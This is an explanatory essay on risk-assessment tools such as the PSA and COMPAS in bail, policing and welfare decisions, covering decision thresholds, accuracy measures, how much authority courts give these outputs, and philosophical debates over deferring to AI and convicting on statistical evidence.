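# The authority of predictive systems in courts, policing and government

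## What a predictive system does and the roles an institution can give it

A predictive system is a statistical formula or AI model that outputs a probability, score or forecast about something nobody yet knows. Courts use these systems to estimate whether a defendant will return for trial or be arrested again. More than 60% of the US population lived in places where judges consult risk assessment tools, according to a 2019 count cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025). Police forces use predictive systems to forecast where crime will happen, and welfare agencies use them to pick out claims that look fraudulent or households that look most in need. How accurate an output is and how much it should influence decisions about the person it describes are separate questions.

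In Dane County, Wisconsin, people who have just been arrested go before a judge, who chooses mainly between a signature bond, which lets them leave without paying anything, and cash bail, which requires them to deposit money with the court first. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a randomised trial at these hearings, in which the judge received a report from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for some defendants and not for others. The report gives scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. A second formula combines these with local policy to produce a recommendation of either a signature bond or cash bail. The judge reads the recommendation but can decide otherwise.

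The scores are calculated by adding points. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the organisation that supports the tool, lists nine factors that carry points: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and several items about past convictions, past jail terms and missed hearings. In the violence flag table (Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, 2020), a pending charge adds one point, any prior conviction adds one, and three or more prior violent convictions add two. A defendant with all of these who faces a non-violent charge has four points, which is enough for the flag. Without the pending charge, the same defendant would have three points and no flag.

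### From a prediction to a decision

The scores are predictions, but a recommendation also depends on someone's decision about what a given score should lead to. Places that use the same formula can decide this very differently, as Calaveras County and New Jersey do. In the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a 6 on the new-arrest scale corresponds to a 47% chance of staying arrest-free, and the person goes home under the highest of three supervision levels, with phone check-ins and a monthly office visit. Under New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024), a 6 on either scale leads to a recommendation against release if the charge is serious enough for detention to be lawful. A murder charge leads to the same recommendation whatever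 the score.

The difference lies in the threshold, the level of risk at which the institution acts. Sometimes a budget sets it. If a county can supervise 50 people, the threshold is the risk level of the fiftieth-riskiest person. Otherwise the institution has to judge how bad each kind of error is. Here, a false positive is a person who faces cash bail but would have stayed out of trouble without it, and a false negative is a person who is released on a signature bond and then misses court or is arrested. Ben-Michael and colleagues set the loss from a false negative at 1 and let the loss from a false positive, c, vary. For a defendant with risk p, release has an expected loss of p, and bail has an expected loss of c × (1 − p). Bail has the lower expected loss only when p is greater than c / (1 + c).

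If the two errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. If a needless restriction is twice as bad as a missed offence, it rises to 67%, and if it is only a quarter as bad, it drops to 20%. In Calaveras, a person with the top score has a 53% chance of a new arrest, so restricting them is barely justified if the errors are equally bad, and a county that considers a needless restriction twice as bad should not restrict them. Data about defendants cannot determine the value of c. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, therefore treat the choice of threshold as normative rather than empirical, and they interpret part of the disagreement between lenient and strict judges as a disagreement about which error to prefer. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis by Kosuke Imai and colleagues of the Dane County trial, suggests that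 the PSA's recommendations may be needlessly severe unless a jurisdiction considers missed hearings and new arrests sufficiently bad.

This calculation omits whether the restriction does any good. Two defendants may each have a 35% chance of missing court, one because he forgets dates and the other because he plans to leave the state. A text message would probably help only the first, yet both get the same score. Liu and colleagues therefore separate targeting by risk (who is most likely to fail?) from targeting by effect (whose outcome would the intervention change?). Most deployed systems estimate only the risk. That is a serious gap when the intervention is a reminder or a counsellor, and a smaller one when it is jail, because a person in jail can hardly commit a new offence outside it.

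### How much power the output has

An institution can give the same prediction very different amounts of power. It has the least power when one party offers it as evidence. For example, a prosecutor calls an analyst who puts the chance of reoffending at 40%. The defence attacks the method or calls its own analyst, and the judge may give the number no weight.

In an *advisory role*, the institution itself supplies the output to a human, who remains free to decide otherwise. The judge has the same legal freedom as before, but now sees the number in every case, with the court's endorsement and usually with no one arguing against it. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research places the PSA in this role, as information for judges to weigh along with everything else.

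A *default role* goes further, because the output takes effect unless a human departs from it and gives reasons. Only a judge who disagrees has to do any work. Jurisdictions that use the PSA move towards this role through the release matrix, a local grid that matches pairs of scores to presumptive conditions of release. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells counties to limit the situations that justify a departure, since otherwise departures may become the norm. In the matrix from Montana Courts, the grounds for departing include a serious or violent charge and a positive violence flag. A tool that its makers describe as advice can therefore be used in a procedure that works much more like a default.

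The highest role is the *decisive role*, in which the output determines the decision and no human may depart from it in an individual case. A jail computer that released everyone with a low score without a hearing would have this role, as would a fraud filter that stopped benefit payments by itself. Several legal systems restrict this role.

A predictive system's role in practice can differ from its official role. A judge with a heavy caseload who signs every recommendation is treating advice as a decision rule. A system can also have less influence than its official role suggests. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA along with other reforms, but most of the changes in release conditions came at a step before staff had completed the PSA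 report. The scores themselves can therefore have had only a small effect on what judges did.

Three properties of a prediction need separate names. *Credibility* is whether the output deserves belief. *Persuasiveness* is whether people follow it. *Perceived legitimacy* is the public's belief that the institution using it has the right to decide and decides by fair procedures. One can easily exist without the others. Many hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its wide use was not evidence of its credibility, since in an outside test that Liu and colleagues cite, it missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients. California's voters rejected Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment, after advocacy groups raised concerns about inaccuracy and bias. A more accurate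 tool might have addressed the first concern, but voters might still have rejected the measure.

### What "95% accurate" means

A predictive system's credibility depends partly on measures of its accuracy, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that 10,000 people come before an authority and 1% of them (the *base rate*) will commit a certain act. A system assesses everyone and correctly classifies 95% of those who will commit the act and 95% of those who will not.

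| | Will commit the act | Will not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags the person | 95 | 495 | 590 |
| System does not flag the person | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 95 out of 100. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 9,405 out of 9,900. Both are 95%. But an official dealing with a flagged person needs to know the *precision*, which is the share of flagged people who are true cases. Here it is 95 out of 590, or 16%, so about five in six flagged people would not have done what the system predicted.

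The reason is that the innocent group is 99 times larger, so a 5% error rate there produces far more flags than a 95% success rate among the guilty. With a base rate of 30%, the same system would have 89% precision. To reach 95% precision at the original base rate, with sensitivity unchanged, it could produce only 5 false alarms among the 9,900 innocent people, a specificity of about 99.95%. Real tools show a similar effect, because violent reoffending is much rarer than reoffending in general. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that a commercial risk tool's predictions of violent reoffending were correct 20% of the time, against 61% for reoffending of any kind.

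The flag is still useful. It raises the estimated chance that a person will commit the act from 1% to 16%, which may well justify a second look or an offer of help, but is far from showing that the person will probably do it. The system is also very good at clearing people. Of the 9,410 people it does not flag, only 5 go on to commit the act, or about one in 1,900.

Plain accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is the least useful figure. It is 95% in the example, but a system that never flagged anyone would score 99%.

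Many tools output a probability or a graded score instead of a flag, and two further measures apply to these. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 30% of the people given a 30% risk will have the outcome. A system that assigned everyone the base rate would be perfectly calibrated but could not distinguish people who will have the outcome from those who won't. *AUC* ("area under the curve") measures how well a system makes that distinction. It is the chance that the system ranks a random person with the outcome above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUC does not measure calibration, since halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged and so gives the same AUC.

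AUC does not depend on the base rate either. The flagging system in the table has a precision of only 16%, even though its AUC is 0.95, far above the 0.64 to 0.73 that a review of six pretrial tools found.

### Three questions about a tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi argue that good results on all these measures settle only the first of three questions that people tend to merge: whether the tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a human judge, and whether judges make better decisions when they have it.

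A tool can predict well and still be less accurate than judges, because judges see things that the formula leaves out, such as signs of remorse or a gang tattoo (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's examples). Judges are also influenced by noise, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own fatigue. Only a comparison of the judges' predictions with the tool's can show whether the extra information outweighs the noise.

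An invented example illustrates the less obvious step from the second question to the third. Out of 100 cases, a judge alone gets 70 right and a tool alone gets 75 right. They disagree in 25 cases, of which the tool is right in 15 and the judge in 10. If the judge ignores the tool, the result stays at 70. A judge who defers only in the 15 cases where the tool is right gets 85 right, better than either alone. A judge who defers only in the 10 cases where the tool is wrong gets 60 right. Any result between 60 and 85 is possible with the same judge and the same tool, so the tool's accuracy is not enough to predict the court's. A tool that is less accurate than judges overall could still improve their decisions if it were right in cases where they go wrong and they knew when to follow it.

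The meaning of "better" in the third question also depends on the value judgement about errors. A tool that leads judges to jail fewer harmless people but release a few more dangerous ones improves outcomes at some values of c and worsens them at others.

### The systems now in use

Most risk tools in criminal courts are simple formulas. The point values in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) appear to come from a standard regression, rounded to make scoring easy. Even so, under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022), nobody may calculate the scores by hand, and courts may not combine the three scores into one. The PSA predicts missed hearings and arrests. Arrests are not the same as crimes, since some crimes lead to no arrest and some arrests involve no crime.

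COMPAS, the tool that Larson and colleagues examined, is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. The company's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019) describes one module in a software suite that runs from pretrial release through prison to parole. The company publishes little about the formula, though outside attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. In Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009), the scale for missed court dates divides a comparison population into tenths, with 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. A score of 8 places a person in the top three tenths of that population, which is different from an 80% chance of missing court. If few people in the population miss court, a "high-risk" person may still be likely to appear.

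More complex machine learning is rare in this field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one deployed example, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board that combines many decision trees. Most police models either forecast where crime is likely or rank people by how likely they are to be involved in it. Liu and colleagues describe tools elsewhere in government that sort child-welfare reports, benefit claims and housing applications. One housing tool, the VI-SPDAT, bases its score on an hour-long interview full of sensitive questions.

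Language-model assistants have spread through courts more recently, mostly for tasks other than prediction. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges in December 2025, and 112 responded. More than 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by document review at 15.5%. (Judges interested in AI may have been more likely to respond, so the true rates could be lower.) Wu's *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* describes how Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas and a co-author of the survey, has a model turn the filings into a timeline before a hearing and sometimes draft the ruling after he has decided the case. Neither task involves predicting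 what anyone will do. He may also ask it for the weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument. This is closer to advice on the outcome, but the model gives no probability, and no later event, such as a missed court date, could show whether its answer was right.

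## Philosophical arguments about deferring to a more accurate source

Suppose a county has established that a risk tool predicts missed hearings better than its judges do, and a judge reads a score that contradicts her impression of the defendant. She could drop her impression and believe the score, or she could give each some weight. Philosophers have argued over this choice for about two decades, mostly with doctors and scientists in mind. They call a source an *epistemic authority* if it is so much better placed to know about a subject that others have reason to defer to it.

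### Raz on obeying, Zagzebski on believing

The central idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who was writing about governments. On his account, an authority serves people, and is legitimate for them, if they would act more successfully on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by working things out for themselves. His standard example is an arbitrator, who weighs the considerations on both sides of a dispute and gives a ruling. The ruling then replaces those considerations. Someone who reopens the argument and counts the ruling as one more point for one side has not really accepted arbitration.

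In 2012 Linda Zagzebski extended this account to belief. As Jäger (2022) explains in *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski holds that I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by figuring it out myself. The fact that the authority believes something then replaces my other reasons on the matter. This replacement is called *pre-emption*, and it means that I still have my other reasons but my belief no longer rests on them.

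Raz let a directive replace only the reasons that conflict with it, so someone who obeys a law against killing may also refrain because killing is wrong. Zagzebski extended his account from action to belief, and in her version the authority's belief also replaces the reasons that support it. On her view, a judge who already suspected that a defendant would abscond, and then sees a high score, must base her belief on the score alone.

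Even a judge who accepts all this has settled only what to believe, since a good record in prediction is no evidence about where to set the threshold for acting. (Whether superior knowledge gives anyone a right to rule is a separate, political question.)

### The track-record argument

The main argument for pre-emption is about error rates. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a defendant will abscond, a system is right in 90 cases out of 100 and an official is right in 70.

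1. The official answers each question herself and then looks at the system's answer. If the two match, she has nothing to decide.
2. If they differ, she gives the system's answer extra weight because she knows its record. Sometimes this changes her mind and sometimes it doesn't.
3. Where she changes her mind, she makes the system's errors. Where she holds out, she makes her own, and there are more of those.
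4. Any mixture therefore leaves her with more errors than the system. She matches its record only by following it every time.

Suppose that in 100 yes-or-no cases, a predictive system is right in 90 and an official is right in 70. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 34 cases, and the system is right in 27 of these and the official in 7. An official who keeps their own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, will be right in 80 cases on average, compared with 90 if they always defer to the system.

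The argument for deferring to a more accurate system depends heavily on officials being unable to tell when it is wrong. Jennifer Lackey, a critic of pre-emption, proposes that people defer except where they are certain that the authority is wrong. An official who could do this reliably would make fewer errors than the system. Pre-emptionists answer that she would be the better source in the cases where she overrules the system, so it was never an authority for her there. This reply preserves the argument but limits it to cases in which the official cannot tell when the system is wrong, and she still has to work out which cases those are.

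Arnon Keren, himself a pre-emptionist, pointed out that suspending judgment can also reduce errors. An official who answers only when she and the system agree makes 3 errors instead of 10, but leaves 34 questions unanswered. Scientists can often leave a question open, but a bail judge usually has to decide.

### What a second opinion is worth

The rival position is the *total evidence view*, on which a person should treat an authority's verdict as strong evidence and weigh it together with their own reasons. Trent Dougherty, Katherine Dormandy, Lackey and Jäger defend versions of it. Lackey rejects pre-emption altogether, while Jäger and Dormandy allow it in some circumstances, for example when a person knows nothing about the matter but knows that the source is highly reliable.

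Suppose the same system and official answer a question for which "yes" and "no" are equally likely at the start. Suppose also that each is equally accurate whichever answer is true, and that their errors are independent. A "yes" from the system multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9 (0.9 divided by 0.1), and a "yes" from the official multiplies them by 7/3 (0.7 divided by 0.3). If both answer "yes", the odds are 21 to 1, a probability of 95.5%. If the system answers "yes" and the official answers "no", the odds are 27 to 7, or 79.4%.

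The best guess is therefore always the system's answer, as the track-record argument implies. However, pre-emption sets the confidence in that answer at 90% every time, which is correct on average but wrong in each individual case.

This matters when the law sets a high threshold. Suppose a judge may detain someone only if the chance of absconding is at least 85%, and that 500 of 1,000 defendants would abscond. The system flags 500 people, 450 of them correctly. A judge who pre-empts is 90% confident about each of them and detains them all, 50 needlessly. A judge who weighs both opinions detains only the 330 people about whom she and the system agree, 15 needlessly. She releases the other 170, and 135 of them abscond. That is a large number, but the threshold requires their release because each of the 170 had only a 79.4% chance of absconding. If the threshold were 95%, the judge who pre-empts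 could never detain anyone, while the judge who weighs both opinions could still detain the 330.

The even starting odds matter too. If only 1 defendant in 100 would abscond, a "yes" from both parties would raise the chance of absconding to just 17.5%, so "no" would be the best guess whatever either party answered.

Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Judges and formulas both use the criminal record, so a misleading record is likely to cause errors in both. The table keeps the accuracy rates fixed at 90% and 70% and changes only how often the official errs when the system errs.

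| Official also wrong when the system is wrong | Share of cases with matching answers | System right when answers match | System right when answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 75% |
| 30% (independent errors) | 66% | 95.5% | 79.4% |
| 75% | 75% | 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 80% | 87.5% | 100% |

The system's answer remains the best guess in every row. With 75% overlap, the official matches the system equally often whether it is right or wrong, so her opinion adds no information to the output, and pre-emption gives exactly the right confidence. With complete overlap, a match makes it slightly less likely that the system is right, because the official matches the system whenever it is wrong. An official who sees the score before she forms a view probably has much less to add than one who commits to a view first.

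### Has the authority already counted the official's reasons?

The best defence of pre-emption appeals to this kind of overlap. In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann starts from someone who sees red widgets and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. Their red appearance is now unusable as evidence of their colour, not just outweighed, and looking again won't help. He argues that an expert's verdict has the same effect on a layperson's reasons. The expert has normally considered everything the layperson has, and weighed it better. If adding her own evidence moves the layperson away from the expert's conclusion, the move is most likely a mistake. She may, for instance, count the same fact twice.

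Critics reply that experts often have not considered everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully calculated a route at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and left without giving a reason. Bocheński obeyed. Nothing in the story suggests that the instructor knew the trainee's calculations, and Jäger thinks they may have been good.

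Jan Constantin and Grundmann argue that a layperson need not defer in some such cases. Suppose an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible tonight, but a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees nothing. On their view, she may trust her eyes because looking is as good a method as any the astronomer has, so the question lies outside the astronomer's special domain. Jäger finds this odd, since it would also strip the astronomer of authority when the layperson does see the comet.

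Grundmann later says that pre-emption holds only if the layperson has no reason to think that she has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on considerations from outside the field, or that the evidence permits more than one rational answer. He considers exceptions atypical.

That may be right for human experts, but for a points formula the first exception is the normal case. The PSA uses nine factors, so a judge who knows that the defendant has just started a job, or has moved in with his mother, knows something the score cannot reflect. Because the factors are published, she can also tell what the score already includes, which a patient can rarely do with a doctor's opinion. If she sees a high score and then becomes more worried because of the defendant's earlier missed hearings, she has counted those hearings twice. Such double counting is harder to detect with COMPAS,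 whose formula is largely unpublished. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, worries that users of opaque and generally successful systems will assume that the output already takes their own reasons into account.

Another objection, from Dormandy, is that a person who has an authority's word and a good reason of her own for the same conclusion is better supported than someone who has only the authority's word. Pre-emptionists call this double counting. The table suggests that each side is right about some cases, since agreement adds support where errors are fairly independent and adds nothing where the overlap reaches 75%. If the source later loses credibility, for example because an audit finds a coding error in the tool, a judge who kept her own reasons still has a basis for her belief, while one who relied only on the score has to start again. Lange thinks giving up one's own reasons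 is a greater loss with AI, because a human expert can usually offer other reasons to replace them, while many AI systems return only an output.

Another example is a doctor who has always given good advice but one day prescribes 4,000 pills. Lackey objects that if the doctor's word has replaced all my reasons, I have none left for rejecting it. Zagzebski answers that I can withdraw my judgment that the doctor is an authority. Grundmann agrees with Zagzebski's general view but thinks her reply is too quick, because reasons that the verdict has made unusable cannot then be used to overturn it. He would let a layperson reject the verdict only on evidence from outside the field, such as disagreement among other experts, a logical contradiction, or a conflict with another discipline. He accepts that laypeople must sometimes believe expert claims that strike them as absurd, since some of these,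 such as Einstein's about simultaneity, are true.

That seems too strict for a courtroom. A person can be 99% sure that a doctor is reliable and even surer that nobody should take 4,000 pills. If the doctor prescribes 4,000 pills, the person should stop believing that the doctor is reliable. Likewise, a judge who sees the highest possible score for a defendant with no criminal record should suspect a data-entry error before suspecting the defendant.

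Keren bases his case for pre-emption on trust rather than error rates. He argues that believing what someone tells us is a form of trust, that trusting means lowering one's guard, and that a listener who keeps consulting her own reasons has not lowered hers. Jäger replies that trust comes in degrees and that a listener can lower her guard without dropping it completely. Even if Keren's argument works between people, it gives little support to deferring to a risk score, because it concerns trust in a speaker who vouches for a claim, and there may be no such speaker behind a score.

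Lackey also asks what happens to someone who grows up among extremists, chooses extremists as authorities, and then lets their word override every doubt. Jäger notes that the problem disappears if an authority must be better placed to know, as some definitions require. Such definitions determine who counts as an authority, but they give the person inside the group no way to identify one. A court that adopted a tool because neighbouring courts had done so would be in a similar position. Lange adds that a system shows none of the hesitation or incoherence that can reveal a bad human authority.

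### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared clinicians with statistical formulas in the 1950s, gave the standard example of a decisive fact that a formula leaves out. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. A sensible person who learns that he has just broken his leg would abandon that estimate.

Suppose a formula gives odds of 9 to 1 that a professor will go to the cinema. If an official who is right 70% of the time simply disagrees, her disagreement reduces those odds only by a factor of 7/3, which is not enough to reverse the prediction. But suppose she knows that the professor has just broken a leg, and that this is 100 times as common among professors who stay at home as among those who go out. The odds then become 9 to 100, and the chance of a cinema visit drops to about 8%. An official who knows a strong enough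 fact can therefore be right to override the formula even if she is a less accurate forecaster in general.

A broken leg and a defendant's shifty manner are both missing from the formula, but the leg is easy to verify and nearly settles the question by itself, while the manner is hard to verify and settles very little. A licence to override is risky because it covers both. Suppose the system alone gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, and in 20 of its 100 errors the official knows a decisive fact. If she overrides only in those 20 cases, the total rises to 920. Now suppose she also overrides in 50 other cases on a hunch, and the system was right in 40 of them, roughly the rate for ordinary disagreement. Those overrides correct 10 errors and introduce 40, so the total falls to 890, which is lower than the 900 she would get with no licence to override.

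If both kinds of error are equally bad, allowing overrides improves accuracy only when more than half of them are correct. Here, 30 of the 70 overrides are correct. Field studies can test how well real judges do by this standard.

Requiring a written reason, as a default role does, is a simple way to screen departures, since "he is in hospital" is easy to write down and check. Listing the permitted grounds is stricter but partly defeats the purpose, because a county could often add to the formula whatever it can list in advance, and the licence to depart is most valuable for facts that nobody thought of. Some official grounds do not supply information the formula lacks, as a broken leg does. Montana's matrix allows departures for a violent charge, yet the PSA's nine factors already include whether the current charge is violent. A departure on that ground may instead express a view about which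 errors are worse.

### Can a machine be an epistemic authority?

The arguments so far treat the system like a doctor or flight instructor, and some philosophers reject that comparison. On many accounts, an authority must have beliefs to which others can defer and must give testimony, which requires an intention to communicate. Current AI systems probably have neither beliefs nor such intentions. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) describes Rico Hauswald's response. Hauswald starts from how people actually defer. Because they already defer to sources that have no beliefs or give no testimony, he widens the concept of authority to include AI systems. Lange agrees, because some systems outperform human experts in narrow fields and the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson, including the layperson's inability to follow the reasoning.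 If a definition excludes such systems by requiring beliefs, Lange considers that a reason to reject the definition.

Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, take the opposite side. They argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, which accuracy alone does not provide, and they reject the idea that high accuracy obliges people to rely on a system. They propose instead that when a person successfully makes a system part of her own thinking, the two together can be both an expert and an authority. For a court, this would shift attention from the tool's record to that of the judge who uses it.

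In 2026, Boisseau attacked the analogy between AI and human experts. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (2026), Majszak and Sartori reply that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They see AI as a new case of something that might be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Bell would avoid classifying AI as either, and would treat a system *as if* it were a human witness wherever that helps to answer a practical question about reliance.

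This dispute doesn't affect the track-record argument, which depends only on error rates and would apply equally to a good thermometer, but it matters for the other things experts do. Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority, who helps people see how the reasons for and against a claim fit together and where their own thinking went wrong. A judge who defers to a score of 5 may predict more accurately who will miss court without understanding any better why people miss it. A human expert can also answer a question like "Did you know that he is in hospital?", and the answer shows whether the expert's verdict should replace the judge's reasons.

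Jäger would not normally count a source that is right 80% of the time as an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. Lange concedes that few current systems will easily qualify, but says that narrow medical-imaging tools with rigorous clinical validation come close.

### Lange's four conditions in a courtroom

Lange proposes that users defer to a recognised artificial authority unless the question lies outside the system's validated domain, there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable human or AI source disagrees, or the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. Lange presents this as a total evidence view, but in practice it is close to Grundmann's pre-emption with exceptions, and also to giving the system a default role. The two camps still disagree about a judge who has no new facts but reads the same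 file differently. A pre-emptionist would have her adopt the system's confidence. On a total evidence view, if her errors are fairly independent of the system's, it follows arithmetically that she should keep its answer but with lower confidence.

When a judge receives a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) report with a high score for missing court, domain mismatch is the easiest condition to apply, and it rules out deferring to the score on many questions. The score bears on whether the defendant will miss a hearing, but it has not been validated for predicting whether he will threaten a witness or whether a text message would get him to court.

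A judge has a much harder time getting evidence of bias or recurring errors. She sees one case at a time, and if she keeps a defendant in jail, she never learns whether he would have returned to court. Someone with access to thousands of outcomes has to check the tool and tell her what they find, so this condition places a duty on the court more than on the judge.

A second validated tool could count as a conflicting authority. If two equally accurate and independent sources give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, the probability returns to what it was before either was consulted. The judge's own contrary opinion does not count as a conflicting authority if her record is clearly worse than the tool's.

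The condition about new evidence causes the most trouble. A formula with nine inputs nearly always leaves something out, so a judge who took the condition literally could refuse to defer in almost every case. The condition should therefore specify how strong the new evidence must be, which depends on the formula's forecast. If the forecast is a 90% chance of some outcome, a fact must be at least nine times as common among people without that outcome as among people with it to lower the chance to 50% or less. Real forecasts are seldom that extreme. In Calaveras County, the top score corresponds to a 53% chance of a new arrest, so a fact only 1.13 times as common among people who are not rearrested as among those who are would be enough.

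## Philosophical arguments about convicting or punishing on a prediction

A judge who defers to a better forecaster may know what to believe about a defendant but still has to decide whether that belief is enough for a verdict. Even a high probability often seems insufficient. In the best-known example, published by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977, a rodeo has 1,000 spectators but only 499 paid, and nobody can tell who did. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. A civil claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than false, and the chance that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%, yet hardly anyone thinks he should lose.

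Convicting someone on a probability alone seems wrong even when the probability is very high. In 1979 the law professor Charles Nesson imagined 25 prisoners in a yard, 24 of whom kill a guard while the other one hides. The only witness is too far away to tell them apart, so the probability of guilt is 96% for each prisoner. Ross uses a later version in which 99 of 100 prisoners attack the guard, which raises the probability to 99%.

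This is puzzling because courts accept evidence that is less reliable. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits over harm caused by a bus. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time recognises a Blue Bus Company bus. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. The risk of error is 30% in both, but courts normally accept the witness's testimony and reject the market share. Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, describes the real case behind this example, in which a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car in 1941. She could show only that Rapid Transit ran the one regular line on that street, and she lost both the case and her appeal.

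Courts do not treat statistical evidence consistently. Enoch and Fisher (2013), in *Statistical Evidence*, mention a Michigan appeal court that presumed Hertz owned a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, based on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks.

### Two ways of being right 99% of the time

Suppose a court has a system with 99% precision, meaning that 99 of every 100 people it names as the offender are guilty. It could reach that precision by *forecasting* from facts that existed before the crime, such as age, address and past convictions, or by *detection* from traces that the crime left, such as a face on a security camera or a false entry in a company's accounts. The risk tools that courts use at bail hearings are forecasting systems. Most proposed solutions to the puzzle give different answers for forecasting and detection, even at the same precision.

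Some popular objections do not depend on that difference. One is that the court would be punishing the defendant for belonging to a group. Enoch and Fisher reply that the court would be punishing him for the crime, and would use his group membership only to find out that he committed it. Another objection is that using statistics denies his autonomy by implying that he was bound to offend. They answer that treating one fact as a sign of another does not imply this. Nesson's own explanation was that the public would not accept such verdicts, but Enoch and Fisher doubt that courts should cater to this reaction if nothing else justifies it.

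### Causes, counterfactuals and incentives

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1986 that evidence about an individual needs an appropriate causal link to the fact it supports. When a witness testifies that the bus in an accident was blue, the bus's colour caused the testimony, but it did not cause the market share of the company that runs blue buses. A system that detects traces of a crime passes this test when it works properly, because the crime produced the traces, but a forecasting system fails because its inputs existed before the crime.

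Enoch and Fisher object that a court may need expert evidence about a mathematical truth, which causes nothing. They also consider a stadium where nobody bought a ticket. The evidence against each spectator is still statistical and has no causal link to what he did, but it seems sufficient for conviction. They regard Thomson's exception for certainty as ad hoc. The exception would also have an odd result for forecasting systems, since one with 99.99% precision could never support a conviction alone but one with 100% precision could.

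Enoch and colleagues start instead from a lottery. If your ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of winning, you don't know that it has lost until you see the result, however confident you are. If you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, you do know, even if a possible misprint leaves the same one-in-a-million chance that you won. They explain the difference by *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if you probably wouldn't have held it if it were false. If your ticket had won, the newspaper would probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same.

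A forecasting system can distinguish very well between people and still fail this test. Suppose it flags a man with a long criminal record. If he had stayed at home on the night of the crime, his age, address and record would have been the same, and so would the system's output. A system that used his messages about the planned burglary might pass, since he would probably have written different messages if he had dropped the plan. A court cannot tell from a system's precision alone whether it passes the test.

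Smith doubts that sensitivity separates good evidence from bad. In his example, police find Joe with a television from a looted shop. People carried out 100 televisions and paid for only one. If Joe stole his on impulse, he would otherwise have left with nothing, so the evidence against him is sensitive to his guilt. Convicting him on it would still be wrong. Conversely, a witness with a grudge against the Blue Bus Company may tell the truth but would have lied if she had needed to. Her testimony is not sensitive, yet a court that doesn't know about her grudge may rely on it. Worse, a court often cannot tell whether evidence is sensitive without first knowing whether the defendant is guilty.

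Enoch and colleagues themselves do not think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They imagine choosing between two legal systems for your children, one that convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge and another that convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism.

They distrust statistics because of how convicting on them affects incentives, an argument they adapt from Chris Sanchirico's work on character evidence. Suppose a stadium ticket costs $50 and the fine for gatecrashing is $500. If cameras lead to the conviction of 40% of gatecrashers and 1% of ticket holders, gatecrashing raises a spectator's expected fine by $195, so he should buy a ticket. But if 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court convicts on that figure alone, he will pay the fine whether or not he buys a ticket, so gatecrashing saves him $50.

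The same problem would affect a man whose record guarantees that a forecasting system will flag him. He loses much of his reason to obey the law. If he and others like him offend more as a result, the system's precision will rise, so an audit could show an improvement while the system was causing crime.

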